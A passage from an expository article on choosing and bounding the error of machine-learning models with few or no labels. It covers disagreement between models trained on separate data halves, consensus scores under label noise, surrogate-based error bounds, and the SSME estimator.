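| Holdout validation | 0.83 | 2.18 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 2-fold cross-validation | 0.68 | 1.73 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 4.99 |
| Lowest V, two separate halves | 0.22 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Lowest V, five overlapping folds | 0.25 | 2.29 | 0.48 | 1.01 | 5.05 |

With two separate halves, the rule had 60% less regret than holdout validation and 44% less than two-fold cross-validation. It matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation. The absolute differences are small. The 60% reduction is 0.8 percentage points, while a random choice would have a regret of 8.5 points. Averaging V over three different ways of halving the data lowered the regret to 0.31 points, which was significantly better than five-fold cross-validation and still took less computation.

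Two-fold cross-validation uses the same two trained models, so the improvement comes from how they are compared. Cross-validation checks each model against noisy labels, which adds random variation to the measured errors. Disagreement avoids this noise and can use all available unlabelled inputs. In these experiments, the unlabelled inputs were the test inputs, which may have given the disagreement rule a slight advantage.

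The difference is larger when the validation set is small. In a separate experiment with symmetric noise and 12 training samples per candidate, holdout validation's regret rose from 0.31 to 0.94 points when there were only 40 validation labels. Choosing by V had a regret of 0.10 points, which doesn't depend on the number of validation labels.

All of Nikolaou's experiments used small datasets and small networks. Whether the rule works for choosing between large networks is untested.

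### Separate halves and separate seeds

The rule uses separate halves of the data because copies trained on the same wrong label tend to repeat it on similar inputs. Choosing by V from five-fold cross-validation models, whose training sets overlap, gave almost twice the regret of using two halves. Most of the difference came from class-dependent noise, and the 95% interval for the overall difference just includes zero.

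Two models trained on the same training set with different seeds are trained on the same wrong labels, so the agreement score measures only the part of V that comes from the seed. For the decision tree, disagreement between models that differ only in seed is about a third of the disagreement between models trained on separate samples.

Neural networks may be less affected. In Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, networks that differed only in initial weights disagreed nearly as often as networks that also had different training images. But those networks were trained on ordinary labels. If many training labels are wrong, high agreement between networks trained with different seeds could mean that they ignore the wrong labels on new inputs, or that they all repeat the same mistakes. Training the networks on separate halves of the data would help distinguish the two.

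### Underfitting models and one-sided noise

Disagreement is a poor way to choose between models when some are too simple for the problem. A linear model may give nearly the same predictions whichever sample it is trained on and still be wrong on many inputs. When Nikolaou expanded the six candidates to 19, including shallow trees and heavily constrained linear models, choosing by V from two halves had a regret of 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation and 9.9 for a random choice.

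Discarding candidates that don't fit the training labels only reduced the regret to 4.6 points. This filter removed the best candidate in 85% of cases, because when labels are noisy, the best candidate is often one designed not to fit all of them.

Nikolaou's remedy is to compare each candidate with the most common answer among all candidates, the consensus. Let D be the share of inputs on which a candidate's most common prediction differs from the consensus, and π the average share of its runs that depart from that prediction. With two classes, the candidate's score is

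D + π(1 − 2D)

and the lowest score wins. If D is 0.10 and π is 0.05, the score is 0.14. A simple model with stable but unusual predictions now gets a high score because of D.

This reduced the regret among the 19 candidates to 2.2 points, about the same as two-fold cross-validation. Among the six flexible candidates, with the consensus still taken over all 19, the regret was 0.33 points, compared with 0.55 for choosing by V from the same two halves. But the consensus can be wrong. On a synthetic problem, regret rose from 0.3 to 4.9 points when half the candidates shared a bias. Giving each cluster of near-identical candidates a single vote reduced it to 0.9.

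One-sided label noise is harder to detect because it misleads every candidate in the same way. In Nikolaou's two-class experiments with class-dependent noise, 40% of class 0 examples had the label 1, but only 5% of class 1 examples had the label 0. If noise flips class 0 labels at rate ρ₀ and class 1 labels at rate ρ₁, a learner that follows the noisy labels predicts class 1 whenever its true probability exceeds

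(½ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

Here the threshold is 0.1/0.55, or about 18%, instead of 50%. The candidates agree with each other and with the consensus, so neither agreement nor validation on equally noisy labels reveals the problem.

If the flip rates are known, one can correct the validation error for them. Nikolaou estimates them by comparing each training example's given label with the candidates' consensus, using only models that did not train on that example. Among the 19 candidates, this correction reduced the regret of five-fold cross-validation under class-dependent noise from 4.0 to 2.8 points. The correction can't change the ranking when noise is symmetric, so Nikolaou also proposes a rule that applies it only when the estimated flip rates are uneven enough. On single datasets, the rule detected only about half of the cases with class-dependent noise. For a varied set of candidates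 and one noisy dataset, Nikolaou recommends corrected cross-validation over disagreement.

### Bounding error with a second model

A developer who has already chosen a model may want a guarantee that its error is below some limit. *Bound to Disagree* obtains one by comparing the model with a surrogate, a second model whose error already has a proven bound. Where the two models agree, the first can be wrong only if the surrogate is wrong too. Therefore

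error of the model ≤ error of the surrogate + disagreement rate

If the surrogate's error is at most 10% and the two models disagree on 5% of all inputs, the first model's error is at most 15%. The paper measures disagreement on a sample of unlabelled inputs and adds an allowance for sampling error.

The most successful surrogate was a network trained on a random part of the original network's training set. The remaining labelled examples serve as an ordinary test set for the surrogate. The original network trained on these examples, so they can't test it directly, but the surrogate's error on them can help bound the original network's error.

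At 99% confidence, this method gave a maximum error of 1.79% for a network on MNIST and 17.36% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The networks' measured test errors were 0.50% and 5.84%. An earlier bound that also applies to unmodified networks gave 86.6% and 90.6%, close to the 90% error of random guessing.

The new bounds count every disagreement as a possible mistake by the original model, so they are still loose and can never show that a model is more accurate than its surrogate. On CIFAR-10, a compressed network used as the surrogate had a test error of 15.0% and a proven bound of 20.2%. The bound for the more accurate ResNet-18 was 35.1%, although most of the disagreements must have been the surrogate's mistakes.

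This approach uses the surrogate's proven bound and unlabelled inputs from the same source as the future inputs, instead of test labels for the original model. Neither model may train on the unlabelled inputs unless the bound includes an extra allowance. The approach doesn't assume calibration or the absence of modal bias.

Disagreement between the original and changed versions of a model can also bound how much error the change adds, even when neither version's own error has a proven bound. The paper compared DistilBERT and GPT-2, two language models from 2019, with compressed versions that store each weight in four bits. For each model, the lowest bound on the increase in error was about two percentage points.

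### Adding a few labels

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) points out that methods for selecting models without labels assume that their scores are related to accuracy. Its method instead selects inputs for people to label, so that a few labels are enough to identify the best model.

Labels can help even when the examples to be labelled are chosen at random. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, estimate the accuracy of several classifiers from a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. Their method, SSME, uses the probability each classifier gives to each class, which contains more information than whether the classifiers' final answers match.

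SSME assumes that the classifiers' probabilities follow a different distribution for each true class. It fits these distributions to all the data, using the few labels to help match distributions to classes. For an unlabelled input, it then calculates how likely each class is, given all the classifiers' probabilities, and uses the result in place of the missing label. Fitting the method to one classifier at a time gave worse estimates, so comparing the classifiers adds information.

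With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME reduced the error of performance estimates on five two-class tasks by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labels alone, averaged over accuracy and three other measures. The next best method reduced it by a factor of 2.4. SSME's accuracy estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of the true value on average. For comparison, if a classifier is 80% accurate, an estimate from 20 labels alone has a standard error of about nine points.

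The advantage shrinks as more labels are available. SSME estimated accuracy with 5.6 times less error than the labels alone when there were 20 labels, but only 1.6 times less when there were 100. On tasks with more than two classes, some of which used classifiers built on large language models, SSME's error with 20 labels was 2.3 times lower on average.

SSME makes up for the missing labels by relying on its fitted distributions and assuming that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same source. If all the classifiers are confidently wrong about the same inputs, those inputs will look like typical members of the wrong class. SSME would then probably infer the wrong labels too, and a random sample of 20 labelled examples might include none of those inputs.
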